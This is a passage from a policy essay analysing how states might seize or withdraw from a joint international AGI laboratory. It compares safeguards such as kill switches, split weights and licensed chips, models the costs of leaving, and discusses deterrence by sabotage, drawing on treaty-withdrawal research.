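Wu points out that the United States had insisted on the veto during the UN Charter negotiations because it did not want the Security Council to deploy American forces without American consent. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, later refused to weaken the veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body make some decisions by majority vote, and Wu suggests that the Americans missed a chance to bargain. The talks ended in November 1949, two months after news of the first Soviet bomb.

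Abolishing the veto would have removed a legal obstacle to punishing the United States or the Soviet Union for seizing the plants on its territory, but enforcement would still have meant a world war.

An American memorandum from these talks proposed that the treaty widen the definition of "armed attack" to include certain preliminary steps, so that other states could respond in self-defence. A treaty for a joint AI laboratory could borrow this idea by naming the seizure of its data centres as such a step. The members would then have a stronger legal case against a host that had accepted the definition than MIRI's draft gives them against a state that merely trains a model.

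### Remedies for an AI laboratory

The planners of 1946 could expect a year's delay because making bombs takes time. The designers of an AI laboratory would have to build in a delay or ensure that the host gained very little by seizing it. The table lists six proposals, and its last column is a rough judgment.

| Remedy | What it needs | Whom it binds | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed data centres | Sites, power and a copy of the model in several countries | Hosts with a small share of the chips | Companies already build across borders |
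| Shared kill switches | Switches that still work after the host has taken the site | Every host that accepts them | A proposal without a published design |
| Split weights | Encryption and agreement among most founders | Every founder, but only for stored models | The mathematics is old; no joint laboratory has used it |
| Chips with expiring licences | New tamper-resistant chips and several licensing governments | Any host that cannot make its own chips | Research designs |
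| Hosting in a third country | A trusted country with enough electricity | The great powers, unless one invades | Familiar in law; politically unlikely |
| Siting within reach of attack | An exposed site and a believable threat | Small hosts | Available, but dangerous to use |

### Spreading the data centres

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill gives two reasons for putting half of the project's compute in the United States: it makes the project more attractive to the US government, and electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand than in the other likely founding countries. Both reasons are sensible, but the eight other founders would share the remaining half, an average of 6.25% each, so the United States could seize eight times as much compute as the average founder among them. Together the eight could match it, but only if they all acted at once and could run their scattered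 sites as a single laboratory.

With equal shares, by contrast, any founder that seized its ninth of the project's compute would face eight times as much in the other founders' hands. But the balance also depends on compute outside the project. Most of the world's AI compute is in American hands, and under a monopoly the United States would keep much of it for running models. The other founders would need far more than half the project's chips to offset that.

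Each host would also need a usable copy of the latest model, since a data centre without the weights cannot replace the one that a partner has seized. Each extra copy increases the risk of theft. If the chance of theft is 5% a year at each site and thefts are independent, the yearly chance that at least one copy is stolen rises from 5% with one site to about 37% with nine (1 − 0.95⁹).

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without a government's help, it may be impossible to keep a determined state from stealing weights. At a joint laboratory, much of that help would have to come from the host's own security services. They would know the building better than anyone, which would help them protect the weights from other states but would also make it easier for the host to steal them.

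### Shared kill switches

MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States takes full control of them once the project has created AGI. A working switch would leave the host with unusable chips and restore some of the delay that the planners of 1946 counted on, but the host would still have any weights it had already copied.

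The main difficulty is that the host has physical control. Its engineers would have maintained the building for years before any quarrel, and the other founders would have to trust that their switches still worked. They could test the switches only by shutting down part of the laboratory.

If any one of nine governments can switch off the project, any of them can also use the switch for blackmail in disputes over fishing rights or tariffs, and an outside state can pressure whichever government is weakest. Requiring three governments to act together would make this harder, but it would also give a host that had seized the site more time to talk two of them out of it.

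In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. He describes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This greatly reduces the scope for blackmail, but it also weakens the protection against seizure. If ownership followed the founders' planned investments, the United States would own about 78% of their chips, and the other eight together could destroy only the remaining 22%. A host ready to break the treaty would probably accept that loss.

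### Splitting the weights

The laboratory could instead lock its models so that no government can open them alone. To implement MacAskill's rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree, Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method from 1979. It relies on the fact that k points determine a curve of degree k − 1. For example, two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

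To require six founders out of nine, the laboratory would encrypt the weights and turn the decryption key into a number. It would draw a random curve of degree five that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five could not even narrow it down, because for every possible key there is a curve through their five points. (In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, but the principle is the same.)

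The method constrains the United States as much as New Zealand, although the United States can take ordinary decisions alone under the voting shares. The five English-speaking founders would be one part short of unlocking a model. Any four founders could keep a model locked by withholding their parts, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have a joint veto. They might use it to stop an abuse or to bargain over something else. If four parts were lost or destroyed, the model would stay locked permanently.

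However, splitting the key protects only a stored model. The laboratory has to unlock a model to run it or train it further, and from then on the protection depends on the chips and the people in the building. Splitting the key would therefore work best for backup copies and for finished models that the laboratory had decided not to use. It would do much less to protect the model in daily use, which a host would probably want most.

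### Chips that need a renewed licence

Several research groups want to build usage limits into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another licence. If the founders licensed 10^26 FLOP at a time, a host that seized the site just after a renewal could complete only a tenth of a 10^27 FLOP run.

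*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. The design would have to be open to inspection by every party and resist tampering by a state. Early versions may have to compromise on security.

How well licensing works against a host depends on who issues the licences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several arrangements. In one, each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding a licence. This would stop a host quickly, but every bloc could also blackmail the rest. In another, a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so a chip stops only if all of them refuse. This makes blackmail very difficult, but a host that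 was one of those states could license itself. For a joint laboratory, requiring approval from a majority that includes states other than the host would be better than either arrangement.

The same work proposes a similar compromise for the rules built into the chips. All the major states would have to sign any change, and the rules would expire after perhaps three months. If the states could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so no single government could win concessions by threatening to let them lapse. The chips might also always permit small clusters and models that the authorities had already approved, so a dispute about the laboratory need not switch off a hospital's computers.

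The large advantage of licences over a treaty promise is that the host cannot cancel them by announcing that it has left. To escape them, it would have to make or obtain unrestricted chips, and no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced ones. The other members would notice the attempt and have time to react. Of the six remedies, licences come closest to restoring the year of warning.

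Tamper-resistant controls on chips are also the furthest from use. Under the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the coalition would still have to develop them. Until then it would rely on inspectors, who could raise the alarm if soldiers arrived but could not stop them. A monopoly founded soon would start with ordinary chips and replace them over several years, during which the controls would not constrain its host.

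Emery‑Xu and colleagues discuss training runs that cannot start until several powers have supplied "keys". They think China and the United States would more readily give each other a key to a third party's system than to their own. This favours a joint laboratory over locks on national ones. They add that a rival will trust a lock only if it can examine the design, but publishing the design makes tampering easier, and nobody has resolved this conflict.

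Even with good hardware locks, a state that secretly unlocked its own chips while everyone else's stayed locked could build a lead before the others caught up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore concludes that agreements based on verification alone are probably more stable, since each side can abandon the rules as soon as it catches the other breaking them. This is persuasive for two blocs with their own laboratories, but members of a monopoly would have no separate AI program to resume if they caught the host breaking the rules.

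A simple model in the same work points to the same conclusion. In it, two rival blocs would keep to an agreement if each saw a 10% chance of catastrophe in a renewed race, valued winning only moderately more than the existing balance, and had at most a 75% chance of winning by breaking the agreement first. The 75% limit is reasonable for two blocs of similar strength, but a state that has just seized the world's only frontier laboratory might put its chances much higher.

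### Third countries and exposed sites

A small neutral host such as Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, would have fewer chips of its own to run a stolen model and fewer researchers to improve it. It would also have more to fear from sanctions. This remedy is the easiest to arrange legally, because governments have long experience with headquarters agreements for international bodies. But the country would need enough electricity for the largest data centre in the world, and hosting the laboratory would make it an attractive target for any great power that could invade it.

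Emery‑Xu and colleagues point to Taiwan, which produces a very large share of the world's advanced chips and is highly vulnerable to the leading powers. Nobody planned this concentration as a safeguard. A joint laboratory in a similarly exposed place would give every major power what Emery‑Xu and colleagues call a "killswitch", because a credible threat of a conventional strike might be enough to restrain whoever controlled the site. They suggest a treaty could keep large data centres visible and vulnerable, with wording like the ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment.

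This needs no new technology, and the threat is believable against a small host. It is much less believable against the United States, where a strike on a data centre in Texas could begin a nuclear war. A missile also cannot destroy weights that have already been taken elsewhere. The same exposure would let a hostile outsider or a nervous member halt the project when the host had done nothing wrong. Ruritania's neighbours would at least have had months to check whether it had.

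The United States has little reason to accept either kind of site, or any other remedy that would bind it. A neutral site is more plausible if China is a founder, since neither power would want the laboratory in the other's territory.

### Seizure under coexistence

A host gains less by seizing the joint laboratory if members keep laboratories of their own. The three hypothetical states in the breakout example illustrate how much less. Suppose the host takes the newest model on the first day, and each of the other states starts work when it finds out. The host's lead over each state is then that state's breakout time plus any delay in discovery.

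| What the other member has | Lead after an open seizure | Lead if the copying goes unnoticed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped frontier laboratory | Little or none | Little or none |
| Capped laboratory (A) | 7 months | 13 months |
| Chips only (B) | 15 months | 21 months |
| Neither (C) | 24 months | 30 months |

These figures measure only how long the others would need to match the stolen model, and the host would meanwhile be working on its successor. A monopoly could do as well as the first row if every major member hosted a working site with its own copy of the weights. This is the same strategic balance as in 1946, but it requires distributing the weights widely, which the laboratory's security staff would be trying to prevent.

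One weakness of coexistence is that a host with a national laboratory already has a loyal team that could put the seized chips to work the same week. Under a monopoly, the host's best researchers might be scattered among foreign colleagues at several sites. If the host was already the leading AI power, the extra chips could widen its lead. The danger is smaller in a partnership like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose, which includes neither the United States nor China. A member that seized the shared data centres would gain a model roughly as good as those that American and Chinese companies already sell. Its partners would lose their investment, and any that had let their own frontier teams dissolve would have to buy models from those companies.

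## The cost of leaving under each design

How much a state loses by leaving depends on which state it is as well as on the design. A host that seizes the joint laboratory gives up very little, while a small member that leaves may lose its only access to frontier AI. A leaver loses the benefits of membership, pays to rebuild, is exposed for a time to states with better AI, and risks penalties that range from lost trade to an attack on its data centres.

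A government would weigh these costs against what it hopes to gain alone and against the danger of staying in an agreement that others may be about to leave. It has reason to leave if

G + qW > B + R + E + P.

The terms on the left are the gain from going alone (G), the probability that another state breaks the agreement within a year (q), and what the government would lose by waiting for that to happen (W). The terms on the right are the benefits given up (B), the cost of rebuilding (R), exposure while rebuilding (E), and expected penalties (P).

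### Three members compared

Nobody can put reliable dollar figures on these terms, but a rough scale shows how they change. One point is what a month's use of the joint laboratory's newest model is worth to the member concerned. Breakout times come from the earlier example of three departing states: 7 months with a capped national laboratory, 15 with chips but no laboratory, and 24 with neither. A host that seizes the joint laboratory needs no time. Every other number in the next table is an assumption. "Coexistence" means capped national laboratories unless the text says otherwise.

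| Assumption, in points | Monopoly | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost per month without a frontier model | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exposure per month without a frontier model | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuilding (host / large non-host / small member) | 3 / 5 / 20 | 3 / 1 / 20 |
| Chance of serious retaliation, which costs 50 points (same order) | 10% / 40% / 80% | 10% / 10% / 10% |
| Host's gain per month of lead over the next member | 2 | 2 |
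| Other leavers' gain from a model that nobody can switch off | 20 | 10 |

Under a monopoly, a state that leaves has no other supplier, so it loses the full value of access. Under coexistence, its own capped model or a commercial one replaces most of what it loses. Retaliation is more likely under a monopoly, where any large outside training run is a breach. It is also more likely against a weak state than a strong one. Only the host gains a lead by leaving, because the joint laboratory already has the model that the other leavers are trying to build.

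| Leaver | Breakout time (months) | B | R | E | P | Cost | Gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host, monopoly | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 30 | +22 |
| Large non-host, monopoly | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 55 | 20 | −35 |
| Small member, monopoly | 24 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 108 | 20 | −88 |
| Host, coexistence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| Large non-host, coexistence | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
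| Small member, coexistence | 24 | 5 | 20 | 24 | 5 | 54 | 10 | −44 |

The host loses 8 points under either design, but its lead over the best-placed other member is 15 months under a monopoly and 7 months under coexistence. If national laboratories were uncapped, the host would gain no lead and would still lose 8 points by seizing anything.

The monopoly greatly increases what everyone else would lose by leaving. A large non-host would be worse off leaving even if nobody retaliated, because it would still lose 35 points and gain only 20. If it left with a usable copy of the weights, however, it would have a model at once and its loss would fall to 25 points, mostly from the risk of retaliation. The rules on who holds the weights may therefore matter more than the length of the notice period.

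A small member would more likely leave without rebuilding anything. Under coexistence, it could buy models from another supplier and save the 20 points. Under MacAskill's draft for Forethought, it could still pay for access to some models as a non-member in good standing, but it would be buying from the project it had just left.

### When fear changes the answer

The table leaves out q, the chance that another party breaks the agreement. Suppose the large non-host thinks the host may seize the laboratory in twelve months. If the non-host leaves now, it will have been rebuilding for twelve months by the time of any seizure. Suppose also that after a seizure it loses 5 points for each month it lacks a frontier model, because the host is then unrestrained.

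Under a monopoly, the large non-host would lose 12 × 5 = 60 points by waiting, so it should leave now if q is above 35/60, or 58%. Under coexistence, it needs only seven months, so it would lose 35 points by waiting. But it would lose only 4 points by leaving, so it should leave now if q is above 4/35, or 11%. On these numbers, the state should leave at a lower q under coexistence, even though it has a hedge.

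The result reverses if the capped laboratory protects its owner reasonably well after a seizure. If the owner then loses 1 point each month instead of 5, the loss from waiting is 7 points and the threshold rises to 57%, almost the same as under a monopoly. Coexistence reduces both the loss from leaving and the loss from having stayed too long, and a member's willingness to stay depends on which falls further. That depends largely on how close the cap is to the joint laboratory's own runs.

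### Does leaving a monopoly pay?

The case for a monopoly as the more stable design has three steps:

1. A state that leaves must rebuild before it can train a frontier model.
2. The other members can discover the rebuilding and respond before it is finished.
3. Leaving therefore does not pay, and members stay.

New Zealand or Germany would have to rebuild after leaving, but a host would not. For states between these extremes, the need to rebuild depends on how much a monopoly leaves in place. If AI systems can do most of the work of recovering lost methods, a state that kept its chips could break out in about 10 months instead of 15, and its cost of leaving would fall from 55 points to 45.

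Whether other states can respond in time depends on inspections and political agreement as well as the warning margin. That margin is 17 months for a state that has to build a data centre, but only three months for one that already has chips, and even those three months require inspectors. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA's inspections have applied largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as intrusive. Other states also had years of warning about North Korea and still could not agree on a response.

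Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that when a state breaches a treaty, the other parties may be entitled to suspend their own obligations towards it, but they gain no such right if it leaves by the proper procedure. The remaining members of a monopoly would therefore still be bound not to train frontier models while a former member did so. They could respond through the joint laboratory, unless the former member hosted it, or they could withdraw as well.

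Some of the available pressure is economic. In the Forethought note, MacAskill lists threats that allies could make to bring the United States into the project, such as withholding chipmaking machines, supplying China instead, or closing their markets to American AI. Allies could carry out the same threats to punish a seizure, but these measures would work slowly against a country that already had the chips, so the table gives the host only a 10% chance of facing serious retaliation.

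This conclusion covers only open departure, even if a leaver must rebuild and the others can respond. A large non-host that cheated would keep its access to the joint laboratory's models, and with it most of its protection, while it rebuilt in secret. At the assumed 40% chance of punishment, it would expect to lose 25 points, including 5 for rebuilding, compared with 55 for leaving openly. If it could reduce the chance of punishment to 30%, it would break even by cheating. A monopoly that makes open departure very damaging for the leaver gives a dissatisfied member a reason to cheat instead, so it needs good inspections even more than a strict withdrawal clause.

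### Do insured members stay?

The argument for coexistence starts from the member's sense of security:

1. States that keep a hedge are readier to join.
2. They do not panic when the agreement is in trouble.
3. If one member breaks the rules, the others can answer it.

The claim about panic is true only under the conditions just described. A government with a hedge can wait, since it could rebuild quickly if it had to. It can also act on suspicions when a member of a monopoly could not. Schelling's point about rearmament applies here. Two states that can rearm equally fast have little to gain by going first. A right to keep a national laboratory insures only those members that can afford one, as Spain's years at CERN illustrate.

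The best-supported part of the argument is that members can respond to a defector. If two members have similar laboratories, the first to exceed the cap gains only a short lead. But the other member responds by exceeding the cap too, which protects it but ends the agreement, and any third member with a laboratory then has to follow. That outcome is tolerable if the agreement was meant to share costs, but it is a failure if the purpose was to keep anyone from training dangerous models.

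The most-studied claim is that insured states join more readily, but nearly all of the research concerns the legal right to leave rather than the practical ability to manage after leaving.

### Joining and staying

Helfer describes an exit clause as insurance. A government cannot know how a treaty will turn out, so an easy way to leave makes it more willing to join and perhaps to accept deeper commitments. But members may later use the clause, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this will invest less in the common project. In a joint laboratory, governments would hesitate to pay for a data centre whose other funders might leave before it opened.

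A strict clause, by contrast, discourages states that aren't serious about complying from joining, but it may prevent agreement altogether or lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Helfer sees a looser clause as a safety valve for members that would otherwise break the rules habitually. The cheating calculation above supports the same conclusion for a monopoly.

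Notice periods are one compromise. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied withdrawal clauses in a sample of treaties, which Finke later used to compare notice periods. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on their work for the hypothesis that fairly long notice periods attract members by assuring each state that it can leave if others do or conditions change, and that its partners cannot leave suddenly. The second assurance is worth much less in frontier AI, where a partner can spend the notice period preparing its training run.

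The claim that easier exit deepens cooperation is disputed. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents an economic model in which uncertainty about future domestic policy makes an agreement attractive but also makes a country more likely to leave it. In the model, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. It is never optimal to cooperate fully, or to choose a level of cooperation that rules out exit. If the model applied to AI, it would favour something short of a full monopoly. However, it leaves out the danger that an uncontrolled rival might create, which is the main reason for proposing a monopoly.

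The two positions are compatible if an exit right brings in more members but makes each more cautious about what it commits. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats the cost of leaving as something negotiators choose, through withdrawal clauses and expiry dates, and examines which concessions secure agreement with a rising power. A country that expects to be stronger in ten years has reason to want an early expiry date or an easy exit, so that it can renegotiate then. China might well ask for both, and the United States would have to decide whether Chinese membership on those terms was better than going without it.

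Omitting an exit clause does not stop states from leaving. Helfer gives several cases in which states quit organisations that had no such clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They returned within a few years, and both sides then described the absence as a pause in participation. Many paid part of their missed dues. A joint laboratory could use the same fiction to readmit a member that had trained no models while away, but it could hardly do so for one that had built a rival model.

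### How often states leave, and why

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications for treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost any members, so a few unpopular or outdated agreements account for many of the exits. He excluded notices that states later took back. Many of the withdrawals he counted were routine, as when a government replaced an old labour convention with its successor.

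International organisations are a closer comparison because they have budgets and staff. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) presents a database of 534 organisations and 198 countries, compiled from news archives and the organisations' own records. It lists 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. About 90% of threats to withdraw were not carried out, and roughly half of the states that left later rejoined.

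On one interpretation, withdrawal is mainly a form of bargaining. A government that cannot get what it wants as a member threatens to leave, and sometimes the threat works. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay each other. It won lower costs for itself and cancelled the notice before the waiting period ended. Members of a joint laboratory should therefore expect threats over fees, votes and access to models, and should use any notice period to negotiate. Negotiating would be harder if they had to treat every notice as the start of a breakout.

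Their statistical tests link withdrawal to dissatisfaction, policy preferences far from those of other members, and declining power. A declining state bargains now because it will be weaker later. Nationalist or populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave, nor were members of organisations with tough enforcement.

Under a monopoly, the finding about declining powers applies to any member that closes its frontier laboratory. Even if its economy is booming, its AI capability, which is what matters here, declines as its researchers lose practice and its chips fall behind. Its threat to leave is most credible early on, while it can still revive its own program. The first two or three years of a monopoly might therefore be the most dangerous, and later calm might mean only that members had lost too much capability to make leaving worthwhile.

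These figures come from organisations where departing members rarely took anything dangerous with them. They are probably a better guide to a coexistence partnership, where disputes would mostly concern money and influence, than to a monopoly on a military technology.

The penalty for leaving seems modest. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt identified 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and studied the 222 in which a state was the first to leave. He compared how often fellow members and non-members ratified new agreements with the leaver before and after its exit. Fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer over the following seven years, while non-members showed no similar change. The decline extended to agreements on unrelated subjects when the abandoned treaty concerned security or economics.

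A loss of this size would not deter a government that thought its survival was at stake. The loss would also differ between designs. In a worldwide monopoly, every other state is a fellow member and might resent the departure. A country that left a partnership of middle powers could still deal with the United States and China on much the same terms as before. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth most if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain.

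### Whether exits spread

One departure can prompt another by raising the remaining members' costs, by making them fear further departures, or by showing that leaving is harmless. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits are isolated, except those of powerful states. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight countries followed over the next five years: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia.

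If one member left a joint laboratory, the others would be more likely to leave too, because they would have to pay more. A training run costs the same however many members pay for it. Under the founders' shares in MacAskill's draft, if a smaller founder with an average share left, the rest would have to pay about 3% more to keep the same program. If the United States left, the other eight would have to pay 4.5 times as much.

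Several states may also leave at once because of a single cause, as happened with the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used such mines extensively in Ukraine.

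The common threat explains these exits better than imitation does. The five governments faced the same neighbour, Russia, and had discussed withdrawal with one another, while 162 states remain in the treaty. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the threat alone did not determine the decision. Ukraine could not withdraw in the ordinary way because the treaty delays withdrawal by a state at war until the war ends. It announced a "suspension" instead. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reject this suspension.

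The five could act on their decision quickly, because landmines are cheap and simple to make. Finland, for example, plans to acquire a million of them (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*). The five's ability to act quickly makes them similar to members of a coexistence agreement that already have laboratories at the cap. The episode also fits the emergency that Finke's notice period is meant for, in which a state outside the agreement gains an advantage that the members have renounced.

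If an outsider came close to the frontier, the effects would differ under each design. With capped laboratories, every member with one could give notice in the same week and be ready seven months later, or nine if it waited out a three-month notice period. The cap would be gone within a few months, though the shared laboratory might carry on, as the landmine treaty has.

Under a monopoly, all members would feel the same alarm, but most could do nothing useful alone for 15 or 24 months, so they would more likely press the joint laboratory to move faster. This would help keep the members together but make it harder to keep the laboratory cautious.

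A chain of withdrawals from a monopoly would unfold differently. If one large member with chips left, the others with chips would wonder who would leave next, and each would know that whoever started rebuilding last would finish last. Small members could not go alone, so they would stay or join one of the leavers. After three or four large departures, the world would have several national laboratories and no agreed limits on any of them. An agreement designed for coexistence would at least already have rules for that situation.

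With uncapped laboratories, a chain of withdrawals would probably be slow and driven by money, like the one that followed Britain's exit from the UN Industrial Development Organization. Members would leave as the fees rose or as their own companies caught up. They would not have to hurry, because their security would not depend on leaving before the others.

The institution itself might survive a withdrawal under any of these designs. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations. In later work, they add that losing an economically powerful member can even help an organisation survive, since the remaining members may agree more easily, but that losing founders raises the risk of its death. In most proposals for a joint laboratory, the powerful member is also the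 leading founder and has most of the data centres. Its departure could therefore leave the other members in closer agreement but with nothing left to run.

A powerful member can also leave together with others. Helfer recalls that the United States and the European Communities quit the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the World Trade Organization, forcing developing countries to accept the new terms or lose their trading rights. The United States could do the same to a joint laboratory by leaving with two or three chosen partners and inviting the remaining members to apply to its successor. Most of them would have to accept whatever terms they were offered under a monopoly, but under coexistence those with their own laboratories could refuse.

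### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that left would have to fear sabotage or attack by its rivals as well as any penalties written into the treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers can deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to wreck any such project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs. It could then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

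*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by the threat of sabotage, since data centres are hard to protect and a state that expects to be dominated has a strong motive to attack. It recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to avoid mistaken attacks. The Protective Actions in MIRI's draft would give a similar threat a treaty basis.

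Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a 2025 RAND commentary. They argued that a nuclear threat is to retaliate for an unmistakable act, the launch of an attack, whereas a state would have to strike first at an AI project that was still developing. They also doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a determined program. Jason Ross Arnold argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that governments may misjudge how close a rival is. They can count chips and buildings, but an important advance in algorithms might leave no visible trace, so a government could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

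Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence does not need perfect information, and a project with thousands of staff and enormous data centres would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence. This is convincing when a state starts from nothing, but less so when it has a capped laboratory, because it already has the staff and the data centre and would only have to use them for longer.

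A monopoly's clearer line would help saboteurs as much as inspectors. A construction site would also be much easier to disrupt than chips spread among banks and hospitals. A host would be the hardest target to bomb, but it might be the easiest to sabotage quietly because the other members' engineers would have worked in the building for years.

Sabotage usually delays a program rather than ending it. On the scale used above, a guaranteed six-month delay, about what the 2025 bombing of Iran's enrichment plants achieved, would raise a large non-host's cost of leaving from 55 points to 67 under a monopoly, and from 14 to about 21 under coexistence. The delay would matter most for a host that had seized a monopoly. The host would lose six months' use of the model and six months of its lead, which would turn its net gain of 22 points into a loss of 2. The other members could rely on sabotage only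 if they were confident that they could disable the laboratory and the host believed that they would risk a war with it to do so.
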